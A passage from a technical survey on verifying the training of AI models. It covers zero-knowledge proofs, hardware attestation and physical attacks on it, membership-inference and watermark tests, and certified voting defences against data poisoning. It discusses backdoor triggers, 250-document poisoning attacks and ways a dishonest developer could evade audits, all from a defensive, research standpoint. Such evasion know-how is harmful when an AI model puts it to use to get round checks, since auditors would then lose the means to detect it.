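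That makes it useful for checking an advertised capability. It provides no direct evidence about the training data, and a backdoored model will pass unless the auditor's texts contain the trigger. The loss on a chosen passage can suggest that the model memorised it, but the auditor needs a statistical test to interpret the result. Liang and colleagues obtained their times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers.

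| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training iteration | Image model, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training iteration | Image model, 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| zkDL | One training update | Eight-layer network, 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | One LoRA step | Language model with added weights | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
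| ZKPROV (Namazi and colleagues) | A signature and sums over weight changes, but no training | Language model, 8 billion | 1.5 seconds in one comparison, 122 in another |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | Loss on 512 tokens, but no training | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| | | Language model, 13 billion | 131 seconds |

### The dispute over the largest models

In a study of how to verify international agreements on AI, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated that proving the training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. For a $100 million run, that would be $50 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the overhead on the developer's side could be only 2% to 10%, and that a deployable proof of concept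 could be ready within about 36 months.

These figures describe different tasks. The larger one assumes a proof of the whole computation, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prove randomly chosen fragments of it. Their design works as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The procedure itself stays secret.
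2. **A first test.** The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the procedure.
3. **A record of every step.** As training proceeds, the developer commits to six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the network. All operations must be exactly repeatable.
4. **An outside witness.** A device on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic, so the developer can't invent a record of training that never took place.
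5. **Challenges.** Once the record is final, the auditor reveals a secret seed that determines which steps, layers and entries to check. The developer reruns those parts and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match both the record and the observed traffic.

Freivalds' test would be the natural tool for the last step, but it fails on ordinary training arithmetic. GPUs round after each operation, and A·(B·r) and C·r involve different operations, so the two can differ even when C is exactly what an honest GPU produced. The auditor therefore checks individual entries. If a share f of the entries in a matrix is wrong, k random entries all miss the errors with probability

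(1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is about 10⁻²⁰. Smaller deviations are much more likely to escape:

| Share of entries altered | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them | Checks needed for a chance of 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically 0 | 437 |
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | About 460,000 |
| 1 entry in a matrix of 33.5 million | 99.99% | Practically all |

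Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose the 1% threshold as a setting and haven't established how much harm a developer could do below it. They expect the hashes of later results and of network traffic to expose some smaller changes, but they present this as extra protection, not a theorem.

Sampling also saves work across steps. By their estimate, proving every multiplication in one step of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, or 174 years at the speed they assume for 1,024 GPUs. Sampling entries reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which would take about seven hours and cost $14,000. Doing this for every step of a 100,000-step run would still cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million training budget. Their suggested audit costs $326,000 and covers only ten steps in full, along with thousands of smaller checks on single layers and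 operations.

The guarantee for a whole run is therefore similar to that of partial replay. If 1% of steps are bad and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every bad one is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If only one of 100,000 steps is bad, the chance of missing it is 99%. Unlike replay, the proof keeps the data and weights hidden from the auditor and needs no margin for hardware noise. But a replay that reproduces a step exactly would also reveal a single wrong entry, which the sampled proof would almost certainly miss.

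Large amounts of undeclared data are easy to catch. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, opening the inputs of Q random steps exposes this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For 99% confidence, two openings are enough if the developer used ten times the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more than declared. To find a single undeclared batch in 100,000 steps with the same confidence, the auditor would have to open the inputs of 99,000.

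### Proving a statement about the corpus

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also let a developer promise that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of the committed corpus. The auditor draws n random documents, and the developer proves how many of them the classifier flags. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the sample can mislead. If p is the share flagged in the whole corpus and p̂ the share flagged in the sample, then

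Pr[p ≥ p̂ + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With a sample of 15,000 documents, the true share exceeds the sample's by one percentage point or more at most 5% of the time. If the classifier were a language model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and each document had 512 tokens, proving would take 170 to 250 GPU-hours, based on zkLLMPoT's timings, which a large developer could easily afford. This estimate excludes the time to commit to intermediate results.

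Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly weak bound when flagged documents are rare. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 sampled documents, the inequality limits the flagged share of the corpus to 2.2% with 95% confidence, while solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 directly gives a limit of 0.1%. A verifier should use the direct calculation when it finds few or no flagged documents. Detecting a small attack still requires a much larger sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, the verifier would need to sample 12 million, and running the classifier on them inside the proof would take 137,000 to 197,000 GPU-hours. The proof would show only that the classifier ran correctly, and the classifier could still mislabel documents.

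### Which figures are measurements

Few of the numbers behind the 2% to 10% come from experiments:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exactly repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; a less optimised one adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Constraints per multiplication | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
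| Proof of one full step | Seven hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculation from an assumed proving speed |
| Challenges over a whole run | $326,000 | Calculation from the same assumptions |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

Even the measured slowdown may be too low for the largest runs. It grew from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192 tokens, and many models now train on longer texts. The test also didn't include tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each matrix multiplication between GPUs. The only repeatable settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found for tensor parallelism reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. They believe a custom program could avoid most of that loss.

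They list thirteen open problems:

1. Find a shortcut like Freivalds' test that tolerates rounding.
2. Reduce the cost of a multiplication from about 90 constraints to between 30 and 50.
3. Prove backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a language model.
4. Make the attention part of backpropagation repeatable with a slowdown below 5%. At present it is 23% to 82% for that part alone.
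5. Describe the arithmetic of different chips precisely enough for one proof system to cover them.
6. Build an open-hardware network device that can hash 400 gigabits per second.
7. Match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the training record.
8. Observe the traffic between GPUs inside a single machine, which the network device can't see.
9. Distinguish random hardware errors from tampering.
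10. Cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.
11. Cover reinforcement learning.
12. Cover training that is spread over several data centres.
13. Convert ordinary training code into the formal description that the proof needs.

The third, fourth and seventh problems are on the critical path, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the third the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. Solving it requires a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, with results that match the GPU's bit for bit. They also write, more broadly, that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million or more weights. Taken alone, that statement contradicts their description of zkDL, which covers training for models with tens of millions. But zkDL and other earlier systems convert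 the calculation to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. VeriLoRA proves backpropagation for language models with up to 13 billion weights, at about 250 seconds per step, but only for LoRA fine-tuning and also with converted numbers.

The ninth problem is that random hardware errors occur in honest developers' runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If each fell on a different step of a 100,000-step run, an auditor who sampled 1,000 steps would find one to ten of them on average, and the developer's rerun of those steps would not match the record. An auditor who rejected every mismatch would therefore reject many honest runs.

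The basic design covers only the pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token. This limits its use today, since many leading models use a mixture of experts and nearly all undergo reinforcement learning. The 36-month forecast could prove correct, but it depends on work that nobody has yet done, even at small scale.

### Hardware that signs its results

A *trusted execution environment* replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from a chip. The chip keeps the program and its data in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It also holds a secret key, which the manufacturer vouches for. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware hashes the program's code when it starts and uses this key to sign a report containing the hash, the chip's security settings and a short value supplied by the program.

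For training, the program should hash each batch as it reads it and put the dataset's root, the starting weights and the final weights into that short value. The signed report then amounts to a statement that a genuine chip ran this training program, which read these data and produced these weights. Without those hashes, the signature identifies only the code. Akgül and colleagues similarly say that such hardware alone cannot resolve disputes about which data a developer used.

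If the hardware is not compromised, the attestation report covers every training step, so the verifier doesn't rely on sampling and even a single altered batch cannot go undetected. As with a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't see the data, and the report doesn't show that the data are harmless.

Attestation itself takes almost no time. Training slows down because everything that leaves the protected area must be encrypted, including the messages that GPUs constantly exchange. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that with four protected GPUs, each training iteration took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. NVIDIA says its later Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them in hardware at nearly full speed, which would remove much of this slowdown. Even an eightfold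 slowdown is far smaller than the estimated 500,000-fold slowdown for a full proof.

However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. A company that controls the keys could sign a false report, or a government could force it to. A buyer checking a supplier may accept that risk, but it is harder for rival states to accept because only a few companies make the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer mathematical proofs. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. The easier version of their own design still requires some trust in a manufacturer, because it uses an attested network card in place of the auditor's own device on the cables.

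Physical attacks are a more immediate concern. In October 2025, academic researchers published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to a server places an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from up-to-date servers, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to pass off work on unprotected GPUs as protected. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, treat such attacks as outside the scope of their protections.

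When a developer runs its own data centre, a verifier can't assume that nobody will open the server, as a cloud customer reasonably may, because the developer may be the one cheating. Once the developer has extracted a key from the chip, it can sign any number of false reports, and all of them will pass until the manufacturer revokes the key. More reports from the same machine don't lower the miss probability, which depends on whether the developer has broken the chip, not on how many steps the reports cover.

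Attestation is more convincing when the developer doesn't have unsupervised access to the hardware. Training could take place in a third party's data centre, or inspectors could register the chips and seal the servers. The verifier must then trust the operator or the inspectors as well as the manufacturer. The verifier can also replay a random sample of training steps on its own machines, which would probably expose a developer who used a stolen attestation key to hide widespread tampering.

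## Statistical tests on a finished model

All the checks so far need the developer's help, if only to publish a root or keep a record. A publisher who suspects that a company trained on its novels may have access only to the finished model. A chat service returns only text, some services also return the probability of each token, and an open model comes with all its weights. With any of these levels of access, the publisher can look for traces that training leaves in the model's behaviour. *Membership inference* tests whether the developer trained on one document, and *dataset inference* tests the same for a whole collection.

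### How a test reaches a verdict

The tester first computes a number, called the *test statistic*, from the model and the document. The simplest choice is the model's loss on the document, because training on a text lowers the loss on it. *Proof-of-Training-Data* uses this statistic in its memory test. But a nursery rhyme or a standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model, so better tests subtract the loss of a *reference model* that did not train on the document.

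The tester then accuses the developer of using the document if the statistic passes some threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the document, and the detection rate is the chance of accusing one who did. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the developer never used the document. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average accuracy does not show whether a test can identify any document with confidence. It recommends measuring the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

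Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, run the test with access to token probabilities. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the tester computes several scores for each suspect document and for each document in a comparison set that the developer cannot have used. The tester uses some of the documents to learn how best to combine the scores, then tests on the rest whether the suspect documents score higher on average. The p-value is meaningful only if the comparison documents come from the same source as the suspect ones.

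### One document or thirteen

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how strong these traces are by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion weights. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert into the training data. The model from the original developers' run was a nearly perfect reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions.

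The model was trained once on one document from each of 4,832 pairs that were new to it. This raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to the document left out. The probability rose more for the included document in 85.4% of pairs. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the included documents. At these rates, if the developer had used one in 500 of the suspected documents, more than 99% of the positive results would be false.

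The detection rate for scientific papers rose with repetition, from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were easier to detect, and the test caught 52% of them after a single exposure when each type of document had its own threshold. After the full official process of further training that turned the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

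Collections are much easier to test. With 13 matched pairs, a test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent developers would correctly flag 80% of guilty ones. The test needs 14 pairs if the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if the reference is the public checkpoint from before the final stage.

Tests without a reference model are weak even on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on models with 1 to 32 billion weights and measured their AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best methods averaged 0.68.

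Membership inference attacks can work better with enough computing power. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks with 128 reference models can succeed on pre-trained language models, though few outsiders could train that many. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of documents correctly flagged by this kind of attack, out of all those it flags, drops substantially when models are well trained and only a small share of the candidates are training documents.

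### Why the false-positive rate is usually unknown

Banaei and colleagues know their error rates because they controlled what went into the model. An outsider does not have this advantage. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, write the false-positive rate as

Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained without x

Here x is the document, T is the test statistic, and S is the set of values that lead to an accusation. The publisher can't estimate this probability directly, because it would have to retrain the company's model many times without the novel, and it has neither the rest of the data nor the money to do that.

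Many researchers instead run the test on documents that the developer cannot have used, such as articles written after the model's release. But newer articles differ from older ones in many ways, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that classifiers can tell the two groups apart without using the model. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training documents and pages about events after 2022 as the comparison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the training documents, while a classifier that only counted the words on each page identified 94.7%.

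The blind classifiers beat the best reported attacks on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. Narrowing the time gap doesn't fully solve the problem, because papers posted to a preprint server in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's submission template.

Researchers can now match the two groups much better. In the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, a word-counting classifier does no better than chance at telling the groups apart. But when they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some methods changed by up to 0.42.

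Testing a larger collection does not help if it is compared with the wrong kind of text. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 90% of the inserted text came from scientific papers. This raised the token probabilities of other scientific papers by about 4%, while inserting a paper raised its own by only a further 2%. When the researchers used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 papers they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

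A publisher might compare a model's loss on a novel with its loss on unpublished drafts, but this comparison can mislead because other web pages discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because Wikipedia has many pages about him. Its lower loss on the published novel would then wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the book. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also found that tests often flag documents that merely resemble a real training document. A developer could cite these false positives in court to discredit the whole method.

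A long verbatim passage is more convincing evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce several unusual sentences from a novel word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the model could still have learned them from a quotation elsewhere. The absence of such a passage proves little, since models do not reproduce most of their training data.

### Randomness under the tester's control

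Choosing the test string at random makes the false-positive rate known. Suppose the publisher generates 100 strings of random characters in the same format, called *canaries*. It picks one at random, hides it in a web page and keeps the other 99 secret. After the company releases its model, the publisher computes the model's loss on all 100 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the company never used the page, the published string is equally likely to have any rank, so ranking first gives p = 0.01 and ranking third gives p = 0.03.

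This works even if the model happens to favour some strings over others. One string may have the lowest loss for reasons unrelated to training, but the publisher had only a 1% chance of drawing that one. In general, if there are M candidates and the publisher accuses the company whenever the published string ranks among the best k, then

false-positive rate ≤ k / M

A random nine-digit number gives a billion candidates, so a first place would be overwhelming evidence.

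The guarantee depends on an honest draw. A publisher who made up the decoys afterwards could choose strings with a high loss. The publisher should therefore commit to all 100 strings in advance and use a public random number for the draw. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody copies or discusses it elsewhere. One practical weakness is that a developer's cleaning program may delete a hidden string.

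Ordinary documents can replace canaries. The publisher could prepare 13 pairs of similar articles and flip a coin to decide which article in each pair to publish. Later, it would use the model's probabilities to guess which article in each pair it had published. Random guessing would get at least 10 of the 13 right only 4.6% of the time. At the 85.4% success rate that Banaei and colleagues measured with their near-perfect reference model, the publisher would get at least 10 right about 89% of the time. But it would have to keep 13 finished articles unpublished.

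A *watermark* spreads the random choice over a whole dataset. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026), the dataset's owner secretly picks 250 random pairs of common words and has a language model edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, the owner collects 20,000 of its answers and counts how many of the secret pairs have become unusually frequent compared with all other possible pairs.

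Suppose there are 10,000 possible pairs and 100 of them are unusually frequent in the model's answers. A random set of 250 pairs would contain 2.5 of these 100 on average, and eight or more about 0.4% of the time. If eight of the 250 secret pairs are among the 100, the p-value is therefore about 0.004. This calculation doesn't require comparison documents or access to token probabilities.

In 60 fine-tuning runs on models with 2 to 9 billion weights, this test detected the watermark 58 times at the 5% level. The next-best method that uses only generated text detected it 36 times. The watermark also remained detectable when the marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning text, but Huang and colleagues did not test pre-training, where the share would be far smaller. Two general drawbacks of watermarks, Sharma notes, are that the owner has to add them in advance and that someone else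 can remove them.

### Using an order that was already random

Some datasets already contain a random choice. The questions in a test set, for example, often have no meaningful order. A model that finds the published order more likely than other orders has probably trained on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, shuffle the questions m times and compute

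p = (1 + number of shuffles more likely than the published order) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more likely than the published order, p = 0.01, as with the decoys. Reaching 10⁻¹¹ this way would take 100 billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also use a version that needs much less computation. They cut the test set into 50 pieces, compare the likelihood of each piece's published order with the average for its shuffles, and combine the results. This version can give tiny p-values, but its guarantee is only approximate.

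They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, the test began to detect sets at around four copies. Among the public models they examined, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. But they report 38 such results, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time. The guarantee fails if the order of the questions was never random, for instance because they carry serial numbers.

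Developers usually shuffle their training data, which makes another exact test possible. Later updates partly overwrite the traces of earlier ones, so a model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in its training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the tester takes n passages from a training run and computes the correlation ρ between their positions in the run and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to them. If the model has nothing to do with that run, the quantity

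z ≈ ρ √n

behaves almost exactly like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A correlation of just 0.01 over a million passages gives z = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether one model descends from another. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, they found p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Their method also revealed an apparently false claim about training data. According to its documentation, the widely used model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of a public corpus without duplicates, but the test linked it to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

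For this test, the developer must reveal the order of at least part of its training data, such as the Wikipedia articles. It must also have fixed that order before training. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could sort any set of documents by the finished model's probabilities and present the result as the training order.

| Test | What the tester needs | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document, seen once (Banaei and colleagues) | Token probabilities, similar unused documents and a close reference model | 1 billion weights | Detects 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% |
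| Thirteen matched pairs (Banaei and colleagues) | The same | 1 billion | Detects 80% at 5% |
| Order of a test set (Oren and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 1.4 billion | At 5%, detects 7 of 7 sets with ten or more copies and 0 of 3 with one |
| Word-pair watermark (Huang and colleagues) | Generated text and a watermark added in advance | 2–9 billion, fine-tuned | Detects 58 of 60 at 5% |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities and the order of the training data | 1–12 billion, fine-tuned | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six of over 40 |

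### Why a negative result says little

A p-value of 0.001 is evidence that the developer used a document, but a p-value of 0.5 is not evidence that it didn't, because the test may be too weak to detect the use. Suppose the publisher thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a document once, and runs a test that detects 3.8% of such documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result raises that probability to 79%, while a negative result lowers it only to 49%.

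A negative result can be more informative when the test targets a named collection. The same approximation that gives 80% detection for 13 pairs gives a miss probability of about 1% for 32 pairs. But this holds only under conditions like those in the experiment, where documents entered training whole and near its end. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in one file format and tested them in another, the effect shrank to about a third of its size. The effect also fades with further training. Documents from the first sixth of the 50-billion-token stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by its end, and the model had already trained on four trillion tokens before the stage began.

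Excluding *all* undeclared data is even harder. Like the memory test, these tests require the documents, and nobody outside the company can test for a private database they don't know exists. A dishonest developer can also rewrite a novel before training on it to avoid detection. The order-based test cannot exclude other data either. It identified most of the fine-tuned models correctly even though each had trained on additional text, so a developer could pass it with the declared corpus and still have trained on a pirated library.

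Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They propose a public trust that would license training data to companies and require them to use nothing else. Secret signatures planted in the data could show that a company had used the trust's dataset. They would use saved checkpoints and partial replay to check that it had used no other data. The certificate in *Training Witnesses* also relies on a record made during training.

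### Checking the make-up of a dataset

A regulator may care more about proportions, such as the share of women in the records used to train a medical model, than about particular documents. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023), the verifier trains 1,000 small models on datasets with known proportions. It then trains a classifier to judge from a model's first layer of weights whether the proportion in its training data is close to a required value.

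This works well only at the extremes. On census data, Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of models trained on data with the wrong share of women. It then accepted every model with the right share when the requirement was 0% or 100%, but only 13% when the requirement was 50%, even with a margin of ten percentage points either way. A dishonest developer could also fool the classifier by making small changes to a model's first layer. On one dataset, every model altered this way passed. Training the classifier on altered models stopped the attack there, but on the census data up to 35% still passed.

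A cryptographic version avoids these errors. The developer splits its data between two independent servers so that neither can read it alone, and the servers together count the records and retrain the model. The count took less than two seconds, but retraining even these small models took 18 to 35 minutes and required up to 1.4 terabytes of communication. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest using the classifier first and letting rejected developers request the cryptographic check. This corrects the false rejections but not the 5% of false acceptances.

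The experiments used small classifiers, not language models. Even a precise test for language models would miss a small attack, since 250 poisoned documents hardly change any proportion in a large corpus.

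## Limiting the harm of documents that no check caught

An inspector who recognises only 1% of poisoned documents leaves nearly all of them in the corpus for the model to learn from. A developer can prepare for this by training in a way that limits how much a few documents can affect the model. The claim to verify then becomes "no k documents could have changed this answer" instead of "the corpus contains no poison". A developer can sometimes prove the new claim even if nobody ever finds the poison.

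### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The most direct method is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it for classifiers:

1. A hash of each training example determines which part it belongs to.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with a fixed order and random seed, so that nothing outside the part affects the model.
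3. For each input, every model gives an answer, and the most common answer wins.

Adding a poisoned document changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then k added documents cannot change the answer as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2k

Suppose eight of 11 models vote for one answer, two for another, and one for a third. The gap between the top two answers is six, so two poisoned documents can't change the result, but three could produce a tie. The *certificate* for that input is the largest k that satisfies the formula.

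The developer can compute the gap without a clean corpus. If it exceeds 2k, every corpus that differs by at most k added or removed documents gives the same answer, including the corpus without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors with triggers, provided that the attack works through the training data. When someone enters a secret trigger, the models vote on an input that contains it. A wide gap proves that the answer would have been the same without the poisoned documents, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. A narrow gap doesn't prove an attack, but it is a good reason to check the answer by hand.

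The proof fails if a document can influence more than one part. Levine and Feizi had to correct an existing training program that scaled its images using statistics from the whole dataset, even when it trained on a small subset. Language-model developers share much more between parts. For example, they remove near-duplicates across the entire corpus, so one planted page could cause the removal of pages from many parts. For the proof to hold, they would have to remove near-duplicates separately within each part.

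### What it takes to withstand 250 documents

To withstand the 250 documents in the attack by Souly and colleagues, the gap between the winner and the runner-up must exceed 500 votes. That takes 501 models if they all agree, or 716 if 80% choose the winner and 10% the runner-up. If the attacker replaces 250 existing documents instead of adding new ones, each replacement counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new one enters another. The minimum is then 1,001 models.

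Splitting a trillion-token corpus 501 ways gives each model about two billion tokens. That suits a model with 100 million weights at 20 tokens per weight, the ratio in most of Souly and colleagues' experiments. Training all 501 models would take about a seventieth of the computation needed to train a seven-billion-weight model like Comma v0.1-1T. Answering a question would take about seven times as much computation as with Comma, because all 501 models have to run. The main drawback is that each model is far less capable than Comma.

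Voting works worst for rare facts. A fact that appears in 40 documents reaches at most 40 of the 501 models, so it can't win by 500 votes. Other methods may not do much better, since an attacker with 250 documents can contradict the 40 honest ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) generalises this. It conjectures that if learning to answer a question takes n examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones, whatever the training method. If this is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as few examples as possible.

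Splitting the data also helps with a weakness of partial replay, which usually misses a single altered training step. With split data, altering one model's training changes only one vote, so a dishonest developer would have to tamper with at least 251 of 501 models to overturn a unanimous vote. A verifier who exactly retrains ten random models, about 2% of the total work, would have only about a 0.1% chance of missing every altered model. The verifier would still have to confirm that the developer's service uses these models.

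### Larger certificates from the same data

Later methods get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, whose training sets overlap in a chosen pattern, but this takes more training.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing answers. After the first round, every model chooses between the two leading answers, which usually widens the gap between them. In an example with seven models, one poisoned image can change the majority's answer from "cat" to "dog", but changing the run-off result takes at least two. On three image datasets, adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised *certified accuracy*, the share of test images with a correct answer and a sufficient certificate, by up to 4.8 percentage points. In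 some cases, a run-off with the original partitioning beat Finite Aggregation while using about 1/32 of the training computation.

Simple vote counting also assumes that a single bad example can change a model's answer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many wrong labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models agree and changing any one's answer takes at least 60 wrong labels. An attacker must change at least five answers to force a tie, which takes at least 300 wrong labels. In one test on the CIFAR-10 images, the median number of wrong labels withstood was 26.5% higher with ten models analysed this way than with 1,000 models and simple counting.

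The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers changed labels, not added documents. A similar result for language models would greatly reduce the number of parts.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, unlike a classifier, which chooses from a short list. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two guarantees. *Stability* means that k changes to the training data cannot alter the generated text at all. *Validity* means that those changes cannot make the models produce a particular harmful text.

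Forcing a particular first word can take many more votes than just changing the first word. Suppose 260 of 500 models start an answer with "You" and 240 with "To". An attacker who switches 11 votes from "You" to "To" changes the first word to "To", which may be harmless. To make the models start with a word that has no votes, the attacker has to switch 168 votes, taking them from both leaders until the new word overtakes them.

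In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of *tool calls*, in which a model operates other software, into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call, one short of the maximum of 250 for 500 models.

The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting is unknown. On one GPU, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the models in parallel could remove the delay. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

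Certificates for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on it, with 1 to 4 billion weights. Simple voting protected an average of about six tokens of an answer from being altered by one changed example, and at most half a token against nine changes. The validity certificates, which rule out a given harmful answer, held for longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

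Voting also reduced the success of an actual attack that was too large for any certificate to cover. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, single models shown a trigger mentioned a planted subject, such as Tesla, up to 49% more often than clean models did. With 20 voting models, the increase was always below 6%. Part of this reduction may come from shorter training, since each voting model was trained for 250 update steps and the single model for 5,000.

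These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models in the tool-call experiment started from the same pre-trained weights, so a backdoor from pre-training would be in every one of them and could control every vote. To certify against poisoned web pages, the developer would have to split the pre-training corpus too.

### Limiting the influence of each record

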